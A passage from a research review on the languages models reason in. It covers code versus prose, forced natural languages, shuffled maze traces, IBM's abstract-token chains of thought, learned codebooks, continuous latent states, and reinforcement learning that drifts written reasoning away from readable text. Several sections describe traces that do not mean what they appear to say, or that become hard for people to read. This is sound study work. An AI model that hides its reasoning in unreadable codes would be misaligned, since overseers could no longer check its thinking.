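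It is tempting to credit the language for CodeAdapt's gains, but the interpreter may deserve most of the credit. Let A(m, s) be the accuracy of one model that reasons in medium m, with a solver or interpreter (s = 1) or without one (s = 0). Then

A(Python, 1) − A(prose, 0) = [A(Python, 0) − A(prose, 0)] + [A(Python, 1) − A(Python, 0)]

The first bracket is the benefit of the notation, and the second is the benefit of running it. Zhang and colleagues measured the left-hand side. Worked examples in prose alone raised DeepSeek V3's average score, with all tasks counted equally, from 44.7% to 50.1%, and the full method raised it to 70.1%. The 20-point difference between the prose examples and the full method is the sum of the two brackets, plus any gain from working in several turns. The notation's contribution could be large, zero or negative. For example, if Python without an interpreter scored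 five points lower than prose, running the code and working in several turns would together add 25 points.

The results by task suggest that running the code matters considerably. On Countdown, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 38.9% with prose examples and 98.9% with CodeAdapt. A short program can try huge numbers of combinations, which the model could not do by writing out its reasoning in any notation. On MuSR, a reading task about where people have put things, Gemini hardly used code, and the difference was only 2.5 points. On typos, prose examples did better than CodeAdapt, 82.2% to 72.4%. The model also kept much of its reasoning in English when it had the choice. Code made up about 20% of its reasoning on AIME and about 80% on logic puzzles.

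### Reasoning in a chosen natural language

Studies that force a model to reason in a particular natural language avoid the interpreter problem, since no outside program does any of the work. They also allow a comparison that formal languages do not, because Telugu speakers can work out a sum in their language as well as English speakers can in theirs. If a model does worse in Telugu, the explanation therefore lies with the model and its training.

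Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six open reasoning models on 370 questions, each in 11 languages. The grade-school mathematics problems already existed in all 11, and the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to translate the harder mathematics and science questions from English. The models often reasoned in a different language from the one requested. Distilled-R1-32B almost always used English when told to think in French, and mostly used Chinese when told to think in Japanese. When the researchers began the model's reasoning with a sentence in the requested language saying that it would use that language, the model usually continued in it.

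On the AIME questions, this raised the share of Distilled-R1-32B's traces in the right language from 46% to 98%, averaged over languages, but cut its accuracy from 26% to 17%. The accuracy of Skywork-OR1-32B, a stronger model, fell from 45% to 30%. Accuracy suffered less on easier questions. On grade-school mathematics, Skywork lost about 3.5 points and Distilled-R1-32B gained 1.5.

*Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) found a similar dependence on difficulty. On questions that need relatively short reasoning, widely used languages were competitive with English, and at 32 billion parameters Chinese and French did better than English. On competition problems, whose traces were two to four times as long, the gap to English widened, probably because small errors or lapses accumulate when a model reasons at length in a language it has seldom reasoned in.

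The loss also varies with how much text exists in a language. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025), forcing the language changed scores by only one or two points in high-resource languages, which have abundant training text, but the most reliable way of forcing it caused substantial losses in low-resource ones. Similarly, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models rarely reasoned in Yoruba when asked to, and forcing them worked but sharply reduced their accuracy. Distilled-R1-32B did best in English and Chinese, which Qi and colleagues identify as the two most common languages in its training data.

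These results don't establish a precise relation between accuracy and a language's share of the training data. "High-resource" is a rough category, and developers seldom publish how much of each language their models were trained on. Low-resource languages are also at a disadvantage because they need more tokens for the same content, which *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) calls a "tokenizer tax".

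A model may also answer wrongly because it misunderstood the question, whatever language it reasoned in. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) warns that errors can arise in understanding the input, in reasoning, or in writing the answer. Qi and colleagues can partly address this problem because they varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning independently. Reasoning in English gave consistently higher accuracy even when the question was in another language. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* likewise attributes the gaps on long problems more to the language of the reasoning than to the language of the question.

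Another objection is that a prompt forcing the model to reason in a particular language makes it do something it wasn't trained to do, so the measured loss of accuracy may come from the forcing. Qi and colleagues trained the model further on 100 or 250 worked solutions in each of Japanese, Thai and Telugu. It then kept to the language more often but was still less accurate. A few hundred examples are very few compared with pretraining, so this experiment cannot show how accurate the model would become with longer training. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is sustaining a chain of reasoning in the language rather than obeying the instruction, since models follow a language instruction much more reliably in the final answer than in the reasoning before it.

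*Language Matters* (2025) reports that reasoning in the language of the question instead of English lowered scores on mathematics and academic knowledge but raised them on questions about culture. The best language for a model to reason in depends on the task as well as on the amount of training text.

### Traces with the wrong meaning

All of these experiments rest on the assumption that a trace helps because of what its steps mean. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with a designed code in which every line has an exact meaning.

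The task is to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. To solve it, a standard algorithm called A* scores each cell by adding the number of steps taken so far to the number of rows and columns that separate the cell from the goal, and it always continues from the cell with the lowest score. The researchers had A* print a "create" line whenever it added a cell to its list of candidates and a "close" line whenever it finished with one. Each line gives the cell's coordinates and the two numbers that make up its score. A checking program can replay such a trace and find any step that breaks the rules of A*.

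Researchers trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. One model learned from only the mazes and their correct paths. Another also saw a trace of the A* algorithm's search through each maze. For a third, the researchers shuffled the traces, so each maze came with its correct path but a trace from a different maze. On new mazes of the same kind, the model trained without traces found a legal path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 83.3% for the one trained on shuffled traces.

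The shuffled model usually gave a correct path, but the trace it wrote before a correct path was never valid. The trace was a fluent account of a search unrelated to the maze it was given. In a second set of models, trained on cave-like mazes, shuffled traces had a much larger advantage, 89.1% against 56.2%.

Reinforcement learning on correct paths did not restore the traces' meaning. It raised the first shuffled model's score from 83.3% to 99.5%, but the model still produced no valid traces. The cave-trained model that had learned from correct traces started with the designers' meanings. It moved away from them as its score rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, and the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

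In another experiment, the researchers shuffled only some of the traces. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. The researchers infer that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness. *Position* (2025), a companion paper, likewise suggests that the model may need only a regular pattern to fit. This resembles the finding on compressed text, where models needed symbols that behaved the same way each time.

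A designed reasoning language can improve a model's accuracy even if the model doesn't use it as its designers intended. Adding A* traces raised accuracy from 10% to 80%, but shuffled traces produced the same jump, so accuracy alone can't show that the model learned to run A*. The paper claims only that traces need not have the meaning a reader sees in them, not that they can never have meaning.

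Several things limit what this result shows. The shuffled traces still have the right format and describe plausible moves through a grid, so they aren't random strings. The extra tokens also give the model extra forward passes, whatever their content, which could account for much of the gain over the model without traces. The models were small and, unlike ordinary language models, knew no language before this training, so "create" had no prior meaning for them. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model, and found largely the same pattern, but they caution that its unknown pretraining data makes the result harder to interpret.

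The most serious limitation is that the experiment used mazes. A network may be able to find a path through a small grid mostly in parallel. On the long serial problems that Li and colleagues studied, the tokens have to carry intermediate results, which a trace from a different problem cannot provide. Shuffled traces should therefore fail on problems such as composing a long sequence of permutations.

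### A fair test

A fair comparison of two languages would control for the model, its training in each language, the information in each version of the trace, and the help the model gets from an outside solver.

Using the same model for each language is easy, but training it equally on each is difficult, because pretraining data already contains far more English and Python. Researchers could train small models from scratch on equal amounts of each language, as in the maze study, or fine-tune a large model until its accuracy in both languages stops improving. They would also have to choose between equal numbers of problems and equal numbers of tokens, since the same problems take more tokens in a wordier language. It would be sensible to report both counts. They would also need to repeat each run. In its experiments on reasoning in Greek, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that accuracy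 varied by 7.7 percentage points between runs with identical settings, which is more than some of the gaps between formal languages.

A program could give every version the same information by generating them all from one underlying solution. In the car problem, "d/60 + d/80 = 3.5" carries more information than "the car drives for three and a half hours", because the equation also states how the driving time divides between the two legs. A matched English version would have to include that. The versions would also have to use the same names for things, given how much worse GPT-4o-mini did when numbered labels replaced the names.

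Finally, the test needs each language with and without a solver. Formal code without a solver is easy to arrange because the model writes the steps and works out the results itself. Prose with a solver takes more effort, but a restricted English that a program can parse would work. Testing all four combinations would let researchers measure the benefit of the notation separately from the benefit of running it.

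| Study | Same model | Equal training in each language | Same information | Use of a solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beiser and Penz | Yes | No | Yes, at each level of help | Formal languages with, prose without |
| Beiser and colleagues | Yes | No | Nearly | Formal languages with, prose without |
| Zhang and colleagues, prose examples against CodeAdapt | Yes | Same practice problems, unequal pretraining | Yes, apart from the interpreter's output | Python with, prose without |
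| Qi and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, apart from translation errors | Never |
| Valmeekam and colleagues, correct against shuffled traces | Same design, trained separately | Yes | No, deliberately | Never |

The maze study comes closest to holding training constant, since shuffling leaves the mazes, the paths and the overall set of traces unchanged. But it compares two uses of the same code, so it cannot rank languages. The comparison of two spellings of first-order logic in *Intermediate Languages Matter* comes closest to holding the information and the solver constant, and the difference between the spellings was small. None of the five studies has a model write Python and then work out the results without an interpreter, so they do not show how much of CodeAdapt's 20-point gain is due to the language.

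## Training language models to reason in a code of their own

In the experiments on chosen languages, people supplied the code. When training supplies it instead, the new symbols need an initial source of meaning. Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the abstract-token method that Ramji and colleagues at IBM published in April 2026, uses verbal reasoning to teach the model what the symbols mean, then removes the verbal reasoning.

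### How Abstract Chain-of-Thought works

While the model writes its abstract string, the software sets the probability of every ordinary token to zero, so the model can choose only from the 64 abstract tokens and the marker that closes the string. If the model hasn't closed the string after 128 tokens, the software inserts the marker. The model then writes its answer without restrictions.

The new tokens' embeddings start as random numbers, and the model learns to use the tokens during a three-round warm-up. The warm-up uses 600,000 examples from a dataset that the Allen Institute for AI built for its Olmo 3 Think models. Each example has a prompt, a written chain of thought and an answer.

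Every round begins with training on sequences that contain the prompt, the verbal reasoning, an abstract string and the answer, in that order. In the first round the string is random. For each step of the verbal reasoning, the software generates a random number of abstract tokens, up to half the number of ordinary tokens in the step, choosing each with equal probability. The researchers also tried cycling through the tokens in alphabetical order and favouring some tokens over others, but equal probabilities worked best. From the second round on, the model writes the string itself after reading the prompt and the verbal reasoning.

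An *attention mask*, which specifies the positions each token can take information from, keeps the answer away from the verbal reasoning:

| Can take information from | Prompt | Verbal reasoning | Abstract string | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract string | Yes | Yes | Earlier tokens | No |
| Answer | Yes | No | Yes | Earlier tokens |

Training raises the probability of both the string and the answer. The verbal reasoning can help the model predict the answer only if useful information from it reaches the abstract positions.

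The second half of each round removes the verbal reasoning. The model writes a string from the prompt alone, and the researchers pair that string with the dataset's answer and train the model on the result. They call this self-distillation because the model learns from strings it produced. Without this step, the model could write useful strings only when given a worked solution.

Reinforcement learning follows the three rounds. For each prompt the model samples a group of attempts, each with its own string and answer. Another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scores the responses from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity, relevance and safety. The training algorithm, GRPO, turns the score R of attempt k into an *advantage*:

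Aₖ = (Rₖ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four attempts score 9, 9, 3 and 3, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 3, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the strings and answers in the first two attempts more likely and those in the other two less likely. A penalty stops the model from moving too far from its warmed-up state. The scoring instructions don't include whether anyone could read the string as a criterion.

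### What passes through the abstract tokens

The mask makes the abstract string a bottleneck, and the paper gives a bound on how much can pass through it during warm-up:

I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; H | X, Z)

X is the prompt, C the verbal reasoning, Z the printed abstract string, Y the answer, and H the hidden states at the positions of the abstract tokens. The left side measures how much information the verbal reasoning adds about the answer when the prompt and the abstract string are already known. The right side measures how much it adds about the hidden states under the same condition.

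The bound follows from the *data processing inequality*, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The verbal reasoning can affect the answer only through H, because the mask blocks the direct route. It cannot affect the answer through the prompt either, because the prompt comes first and its hidden states cannot depend on later tokens.

Because Z is known, both sides measure only information that the printed symbols leave out. If the symbols carried all the information, the right side would be zero. It can be well above zero during warm-up, because the abstract positions draw on the verbal reasoning regardless of which tokens fill them.

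Suppose that two copies of the car problem have the same random string, "F C AE". The verbal reasoning behind one copy includes the rest stop and arrives at 120 km, while the reasoning behind the other omits it and arrives at about 137 km. The hidden states at the string's three positions can still differ and lead to different answers. If they do, and the two cases are equally likely, the hidden states have carried one bit from the reasoning to the answer that the printed symbols did not contain.

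The finished model does no verbal reasoning, so its hidden states depend only on the prompt and the string of abstract tokens. Someone with the model's weights could recompute them exactly from these, but the string alone is not enough, because F produces different hidden states after different prompts. F may therefore have no single fixed meaning. English traces have hidden states too, but pretraining has tied English words to their ordinary uses and has not done this for the abstract tokens.

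The bound is an upper limit on how much information the model can use. It rises with the number of abstract positions, and a model may use far less.

### Results

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on MATH-500 (mathematics problems), GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) and AIME'25 (competition problems). Each cell below gives accuracy, then the average number of tokens in the reasoning and answer combined.

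| Training | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.4% (1,205) | 44.9% (767) | 23.3% (3,981) |
| Pause tokens | 78.6% (142) | not reported | not reported |
| Stepwise internalisation | 88.6% (169) | not reported | not reported |
| Answers only | 85.8% (394) | 39.4% (499) | 18.9% (2,745) |
| Verbal reasoning | 89.8% (1,522) | 45.5% (1,106) | 23.3% (4,627) |
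| Verbal reasoning, then RL | 92.6% (1,671) | 51.5% (1,382) | 25.6% (9,343) |
| Abstract tokens, RL only | 82.0% (118) | 41.9% (142) | 18.9% (2,849) |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0% (173) | 44.4% (168) | 20.0% (2,195) |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up, then RL | 90.8% (144) | 50.5% (174) | 24.4% (3,438) |

On MATH-500, the full method came within 1.8 points of verbal reasoning, or nine questions out of 500, while using less than a tenth of the tokens. The larger Qwen3-32B came closer, scoring 94.6% against 95.0% for verbal reasoning. *Learning Efficient Latent Reasoning with Abstract Chain-of-Thought*, a conference version of the work by Ramji, Naseem and Astudillo, also claims comparable performance for IBM's own Granite-3.3-8B.

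The abstract strings account for only part of the model's accuracy. Stepwise internalisation, which trains a model on verbal reasoning and then deletes the written steps a few at a time until it answers without them, scored 88.6%. That was slightly higher than the abstract model's score before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then added 2.8 points to the abstract model's score, but it trained the answers along with the strings. The paper doesn't report the effect of the same reinforcement learning on a model without a reasoning trace, so the share of the gain that came from better strings is unknown.

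The AIME'25 results are weaker evidence that a short abstract string can replace long reasoning. The full method's output averaged 3,438 tokens on this test, but the string can't exceed 128. At least 3,310 tokens, or 96% of the average output, were therefore ordinary text in the visible answer, where the model may have done much of its reasoning. The test also has only 30 problems, so the difference between the lowest score (18.9%) and the highest (25.6%) is about two problems.

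The answers to easier problems leave less room for this. In one of the paper's examples, the model must count the five-digit numbers that are divisible by 5 and have digits adding up to 20. The verbal version splits the problem into two cases, counts the solutions of an equation in each and corrects for digits above 9. The abstract version writes its string and then states the correct total, 1,116. Either the model worked this out before it began the visible answer or it recalled the total from training. In another example, about rolling an eight-sided die until every face has appeared, the visible answer names the right formula and substitutes the numbers, so it shows some of the reasoning.

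### Do the tokens carry meaning?

More tokens give a model more positions at which to compute, whatever the tokens are. Researchers isolate this effect with *pause tokens*, which are copies of a single added token, placed before the answer, that carry no information. With 128 of them, Qwen3-8B scored 78.6% on MATH-500, below the original model's 82.4%, so extra positions alone didn't produce the gain. The comparison is not entirely fair to pause tokens, because earlier work had found that they do little for a model that never saw them in pretraining, and the pause-token model did not go through the warm-up.

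A better comparison varies the size of the abstract vocabulary from 1 to 512 tokens and keeps the rest of the recipe the same. With one token, strings can differ only in length. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents, scores rose steadily from 1 token to 64 and then declined. Scores on MATH-500 also rose, then levelled off. These results are the paper's best evidence that having different symbols helps. The symbols might still only affect the computation in different ways, without each having a consistent meaning across problems.

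Shuffling the tokens of each string before the model answered lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 7.8 points, from 90.6% to 82.8%. Before reinforcement learning, the same test had lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points. The researchers see this as evidence of "learned compositional behavior". Token order clearly affects the model's answers, but a shuffled string is also unlike anything the model saw in training, so accuracy would also fall if the model had merely become used to certain sequences. Accuracy with verbal reasoning fell 11 points in a similar test, but the researchers shuffled whole lines and left the words within each line in order, so the two drops are not comparable.

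Cutting the string off after 32 tokens lowered accuracy to 84.6%, and cutting it off after 64 lowered it to 87.1%, so the later tokens contribute to accuracy. But deleting a token also removes a position where the model could compute, so the drop could come from lost content, lost computation, or both. Accuracy with verbal reasoning fell further, to about 81% at 32 tokens, but 32 tokens of English may be too few to do more than restate the question.

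The last test measures how often the model uses each token. Usage was even in the random first round and became uneven during the warm-up. After reinforcement learning, a few tokens dominated and many were rare, roughly following a power law, as word frequencies do in human languages. The most common token was F. The researchers suggest that the model reuses some tokens for common concepts and keeps others for rare ones. But frequencies alone can't show what a token refers to, because reinforcement learning tends to strengthen whatever a model already does often, which can make usage uneven even if the tokens stand for nothing.

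The paper doesn't report what happens when the model is given a string it wrote for a different problem. In the maze study, traces from the wrong maze trained a model about as well as correct ones. If swapping abstract strings between problems also made no difference, the strings would carry little information about the particular problem. A large drop in accuracy would be better evidence that they carry such information than any of the published tests.

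### Codebooks learned from written reasoning

Unlike abstract tokens, the codes in a *learned codebook* have a fixed relation to the text used to train them, because training requires each code to help reconstruct a passage of written reasoning. *Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cuts text into chunks of 16 tokens. An encoder network turns each chunk into a list of numbers, and the software replaces that list with the nearest of 1,024 entries in the codebook. A decoder network is trained to rebuild the original chunk from the entry and the prompt. Training improves the networks and the entries together, so each entry comes to represent chunks that are useful to group.

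In a second stage, a language model learns to reason with the codes. The researchers replace the first part of each written solution with codes, leave the rest in English, and train the model to predict the whole sequence. The length of the replaced part varies at random between examples, up to 256 text tokens, which become 16 codes. They found that this worked better than increasing the length in stages.

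Both training signals come from written reasoning, the first from reconstructing text and the second from imitating partly encoded solutions. Much of each trace stays in English, and traces were only 17% shorter on average. Su and colleagues report gains of 4.2 points on MATH for a 1-billion-parameter model and 13.3 points on 30 Chinese university entrance questions for an 8-billion-parameter model. The second gain amounts to four more correct answers.

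A choice among 1,024 codes carries ten bits, too few to specify the wording of most 16-token passages. The codebook therefore has to discard information, and the reconstruction target favours keeping what helps to recover the text, which may not be what helps to solve the problem. Ramji and colleagues make a related point when they contrast their tokens with quantised text. A model that doesn't have to reproduce its teacher's reasoning could, in principle, find other routes to the answer.

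Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, encode the entire chain of thought. They draw the written reasoning as an image and pass it through a network built to read text in images, which represents a page with far fewer items than its text has tokens. They then replace these items with entries from a codebook of 10,000 and train a decoder to recover the text. The language model first learns how the codes relate to ordinary text, then imitates encoded solutions, and is finally trained with reinforcement learning.

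During reinforcement learning, the decoder translates the model's wordless codes into English, and a separate model tries to answer the question from that translation. The codes get a higher reward if this second answer is correct. This favours codes with a usable English translation, which the IBM method does not require. Training with this reward raised accuracy on GSM8K-Aug, a set of grade-school word problems, from 59.6% to 63.3%. The translations contained mistakes, such as "miles" for "meters" and "Ethan" for "Eliza".

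A string of six or seven codes replaced about 127 tokens of written reasoning on those problems, but written reasoning scored 81.2%. The results on MATH-500 depend strongly on the size of the model:

| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Codes before RL | Codes after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.8% | 29.2% | 29.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 29.4% | 55.8% | 35.4% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.5% | 69.4% | 39.8% | 54.0% |

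Chang and colleagues present the steady rise in the last column as evidence that their method scales, but written reasoning improved more with model size. It trailed the codes by 4.8 points in the smallest model and led by 15.4 in the largest, although the models that wrote out their reasoning were not trained with reinforcement learning.

A *supertoken* is a single token that means exactly what the phrase it replaces means, so a model that uses supertokens still reasons in the English it inherited, but in shorthand. Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, looked for phrases that recur in a model's own reasoning, such as "Wait, hold on" and "let's check". Once such a phrase begins, the rest is easy to predict, so the model uses several forward passes to produce very little information. They gave each of the 250 most frequent phrases that passed a filter its own new token,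 then fine-tuned the model on written reasoning that used these tokens.

The method shortened traces by 8.1% on average across three models and five mathematics tests, while the same fine-tuning without supertokens shortened them by about 0.5%. Accuracy stayed within two points of its old value in three of the 15 combinations of model and test, and one model lost 3.3 points on MATH-500. In the other 11, the data were too noisy to show whether accuracy had stayed within two points. The filter rejected awkward fragments, such as phrases that run across clauses. Without it, 1,000 merged phrases would have saved about 28% instead of 10%, so most of the possible saving was in fragments that the researchers didn't expect to be useful in new traces.

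### Continuous states

Coconut (2024) feeds hidden states back into the model instead of using symbols. *Beyond Imitation* (Zheng and Lee, 2026) describes Coconut's training as a series of stages. In stage k, the developers replace each of the first k steps of a written solution with a fixed number of hidden states, then train the model to predict the remaining steps and the answer.

On the car problem, the first stage might delete the sentence that works out the driving time of three and a half hours. The model then has to produce hidden states from which it can continue with the division by 1.75. Later stages delete the division too, until only 120 km is left to predict. Training adjusts the hidden states to make the text after them easier to predict, with no set targets for the states themselves. The written reasoning therefore supplies the training signal, even though no words remain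 in the finished trace.

Coconut's successors mostly changed how the written solution guides the hidden states. CODI trains the model to match the internal state it reaches after written reasoning. CoLaR compresses the embeddings of neighbouring words into one input. SIM-CoT adds a second language model that has to translate each group of hidden states back into the step it replaced.

Zheng and Lee object that a problem usually has several correct solutions, and a model that imitates one of them learns its accidental features along with the necessary ones. The car problem can be solved with an equation or by counting minutes per kilometre, but the training data may contain only one of these methods. Zheng and Lee propose reinforcement learning, which lets the model find a method that works well for it. Repeated attempts at a continuous trace would all be the same, so researchers usually add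 random noise to each hidden state.

With a suitable amount of noise, reinforcement learning improved Coconut considerably, but it brought no stable gain to SIM-CoT, which had scored better beforehand. The researchers think SIM-CoT's close supervision by text had narrowed the range of usable hidden states and left too little room to explore. Their own method has the model predict a range for each hidden state and sample from it. It rewards both correct answers and hidden states whose translations are consistent with one another. On a model with 1 billion parameters, it was 4.1 points more accurate than earlier methods and used 3.3% fewer tokens.

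Other successors build the continuous input from ordinary words. In *Latent Thought Credit* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, as usual, but then feeds back a blend of the words' embeddings instead of choosing one word, so the trace contains no definite words. If "add" has probability 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, the next input is a mixture of their two embeddings.

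Rewards for correct answers supply most of the training signal, and the method needs no written solutions to imitate. For each prompt, the model samples two continuous traces and four answers from each. If one trace leads to three correct answers and the other to one, their estimated values are 0.75 and 0.25. Sampling four answers per trace makes this comparison more reliable than sampling one. Another term in the training objective makes the model more likely to reproduce the better trace.

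With Qwen2.5-3B, the method averaged 70.2% over five tests, compared with 68.5% for standard reinforcement learning on written reasoning. The lead grew to 6.8 points with the 7B model, but more than half of it came from one science test on which the standard method did far worse with the 7B model than with the 3B model. Without that test, the lead was about 3.2 points. These advantages are small, and both models could already reason in English.

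Comparisons between papers are even less certain. Chang and colleagues list GSM8K-Aug scores, taken from earlier papers, of 16.9% for Coconut and 7.3% for CODI with Qwen3-4B. The same model scored 27.4% when trained to answer directly. Scores that low may reflect how well the methods transferred to a new model more than they reflect continuous reasoning in general. Decoding studies address the separate question of whether the hidden states contain recognisable steps at all.

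### The dependence on verbal reasoning

When Ramji and colleagues used reinforcement learning without the warm-up, the abstract tokens did not help. Qwen3-8B scored 82.0% on MATH-500, slightly below the original model, and also did worse than the original on GPQA-Diamond and AIME'25. Qwen3-32B dropped from 86.8% to 84.4% on MATH-500. With the warm-up first, reinforcement learning produced models that performed nearly as well as those using verbal reasoning.

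The code that worked therefore developed from English. All three rounds of the warm-up used verbal reasoning to shape the hidden states at the abstract positions, and reinforcement learning then refined the resulting code. With the amount of training the researchers used, rewarding good answers alone could not turn 64 meaningless tokens into a useful language.

This doesn't prove that verbal reasoning was essential. The warm-up also trained the model on correct answers, which alone raised the MATH-500 score to 85.8%, and the model without a warm-up missed that benefit too. A direct test would run the same three rounds without the verbal reasoning. The researchers add that much more reinforcement learning might have a similar effect to the warm-up.

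Other new vocabularies have had the same difficulty. When the rendered-image method was trained without imitating encoded solutions, its accuracy on GSM8K-Aug fell from 63.3% to 21.4%, below the 26.2% of a model trained to answer directly. Supertokens trained well when each one started from the average embedding of its words. With random starting embeddings, training was unstable and the model never learned to use the supertokens properly, though the researchers report this only informally.

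*Latent Thought Credit* avoided the problem with blended embeddings, which needed no written solutions during training. They were mixtures of words the model already knew, so it could make some use of them from the first attempts. A code may therefore not need verbal examples if its elements have some use from the start. Borrowed meanings have been enough in the successful cases, and the sources describe no case in which a pretrained model built a useful code from random symbols and rewards alone.

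Starting from English reasoning doesn't ensure that a code stays close to English. After the IBM warm-up, the objective no longer includes the verbal reasoning, and only the penalty for moving away from the warmed-up model limits how far the code can drift. In the maze study, a model's traces began with their correct meanings but lost many of them as reinforcement learning improved its answers. Abstract tokens could change in the same way, and the change would be harder to notice because nobody knows what the tokens meant at the start.

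## Unplanned changes in the written reasoning of trained models

A model's written reasoning can also move away from ordinary language without anyone planning a new code. When developers reward a model for correct answers but not for how it writes its chain of thought, they sometimes find after training that parts of the chain of thought are hard to read. These traces start from familiar words, so a reader can at least notice the change, but it is much harder to tell whether the odd wording helps the model.

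### How a reward for answers changes wording

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes a model trained with almost no constraint on its reasoning. The company produced this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying only reinforcement learning to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. It received one reward for a correct final answer and another, with equal weight, for placing its reasoning and answer between the required markers. Neither reward depended on how the reasoning was worded.

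The training algorithm was GRPO, the group-comparison method that IBM also used for its abstract tokens. Suppose two of four attempts at the car problem are correct, and one of these happens to use "the halt" for the rest stop. Training makes "halt" slightly more likely along with the useful steps. On another question, the same word may appear in a failed attempt and become less likely again. Training steadily makes wording more likely if it helps and less likely if it hurts, but the probability of wording that does neither can drift up or down.

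Habits acquired in pretraining slow these changes, and so does a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. For R1-Zero, the penalty was small, and the researchers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, or about 26 times over 10,400 steps. The penalty therefore held R1-Zero close to its own recent writing rather than to the text it had learned from in pretraining.

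Facebook researchers encountered a simpler version of the problem in 2017, when they trained two agents to negotiate over a set of items. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), the agents had no incentive to use grammatical English, and their messages turned into repetitive strings that scored well on the negotiation. The researchers then constrained the training to keep the output close to human language.

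### Possible causes and their predictions

One possible cause of odd wording is that it compresses reasoning usefully. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* argues for this by comparing a chain of thought with a human language. Speakers shorten words, as when "going to" becomes "gonna", but a change that confused listeners would not last. A chain of thought lacks this constraint, because a person's confusion does not affect whether the answer is right. The essay concludes that training will quickly push the chain of thought towards whatever form suits the model, but it gives no measurements of this effect.

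Developers can also cause compression directly with a length penalty, which subtracts a little from the reward for each token the model writes. A model could save tokens on the car problem by writing "Rest 0.5. Drive 3.5. Divide by 1.75. 120." This is terse but easy to follow, so a length penalty doesn't necessarily make a trace unreadable. Drift can also happen without a length penalty. R1-Zero's reward did not include one, and its traces became hard to read even as they grew longer during training.

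Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, discusses the possibility that odd words are leftovers, which persist because reinforcement learning strengthens whole attempts, including words that contributed no content to the answer. Jose points to earlier work in which researchers trained only on the 20% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write next, and performance sometimes improved. If a minority of tokens accounts for most of the performance, training may neglect the wording around them. Leftovers aren't necessarily safe to delete, however, because a model may have learned to use a meaningless phrase as a cue to start its next step.

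A more specific possible explanation for traces that switch between languages is that the model was pretrained on several. It can already write the same step in more than one language, and a reward for the answer gives no credit for sticking to one.

These causes lead to different expectations:

| Cause | Where odd wording should appear | Effect of substituting plain wording with the same content |
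|---|---|---|
| Useful compression | In traces that are shorter or more accurate than plain ones | Longer traces or lower accuracy |
| Length penalty | In models whose training charged for tokens, and more of it where the charge was higher | Longer traces, with similar accuracy |
| Leftovers of training | Wherever wording makes little difference to the answer | Little change, unless the odd words act as cues |
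| Mixed-language data | At switches between languages that were common in pretraining | A loss if the plain version is in a language the model reasons in less well |

The causes can also act together. A word that enters a trace by accident may later become useful, and a length penalty may favour a compression that was already useful.

### DeepSeek's language-consistency reward

R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition during training, but it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the multilingual pretraining data, which had especially large amounts of text in those two languages. The researchers also saw more mixing when the training questions were in several languages.

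The direction of such changes may not be random. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) studied GRPO training in several languages and found that reasoning reverted during training to the language that dominated pretraining. Performance in low-resource languages fell sharply. This fits the experiments in which researchers chose the language, where models usually reasoned most accurately in the languages they had seen most. A switch that looks careless to the reader can therefore be a move towards a language the model uses better.

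For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational, readable reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward to the reinforcement learning:

R_language = number of words in the target language / total number of words

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and every attempt in a group is correct. If only answers are rewarded, all the attempts score the same, so none has an advantage and training does not change their wording. With the new term, an attempt written entirely in English gets 2 points and one that is 70% English gets 1.7, so training favours the first. A wrong answer written entirely in English gets only 1, so in this example the answer still matters more than the language.

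DeepSeek tested the effect of the reward on a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, that had learned from R1's output. The model's mathematics scores stayed about the same and its coding got slightly worse. The researchers accepted what they call a slight degradation in return for traces that people could read. The loss is some evidence that freedom to mix languages helps a little. The test doesn't show how much the reward affected R1 itself, which is far larger.

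The formula also only counts words in the right language and doesn't check whether they make sense together, so a trace of unrelated English words would get a full score. An English word that had acquired a private meaning would also count.

### Jose's study of 14 models

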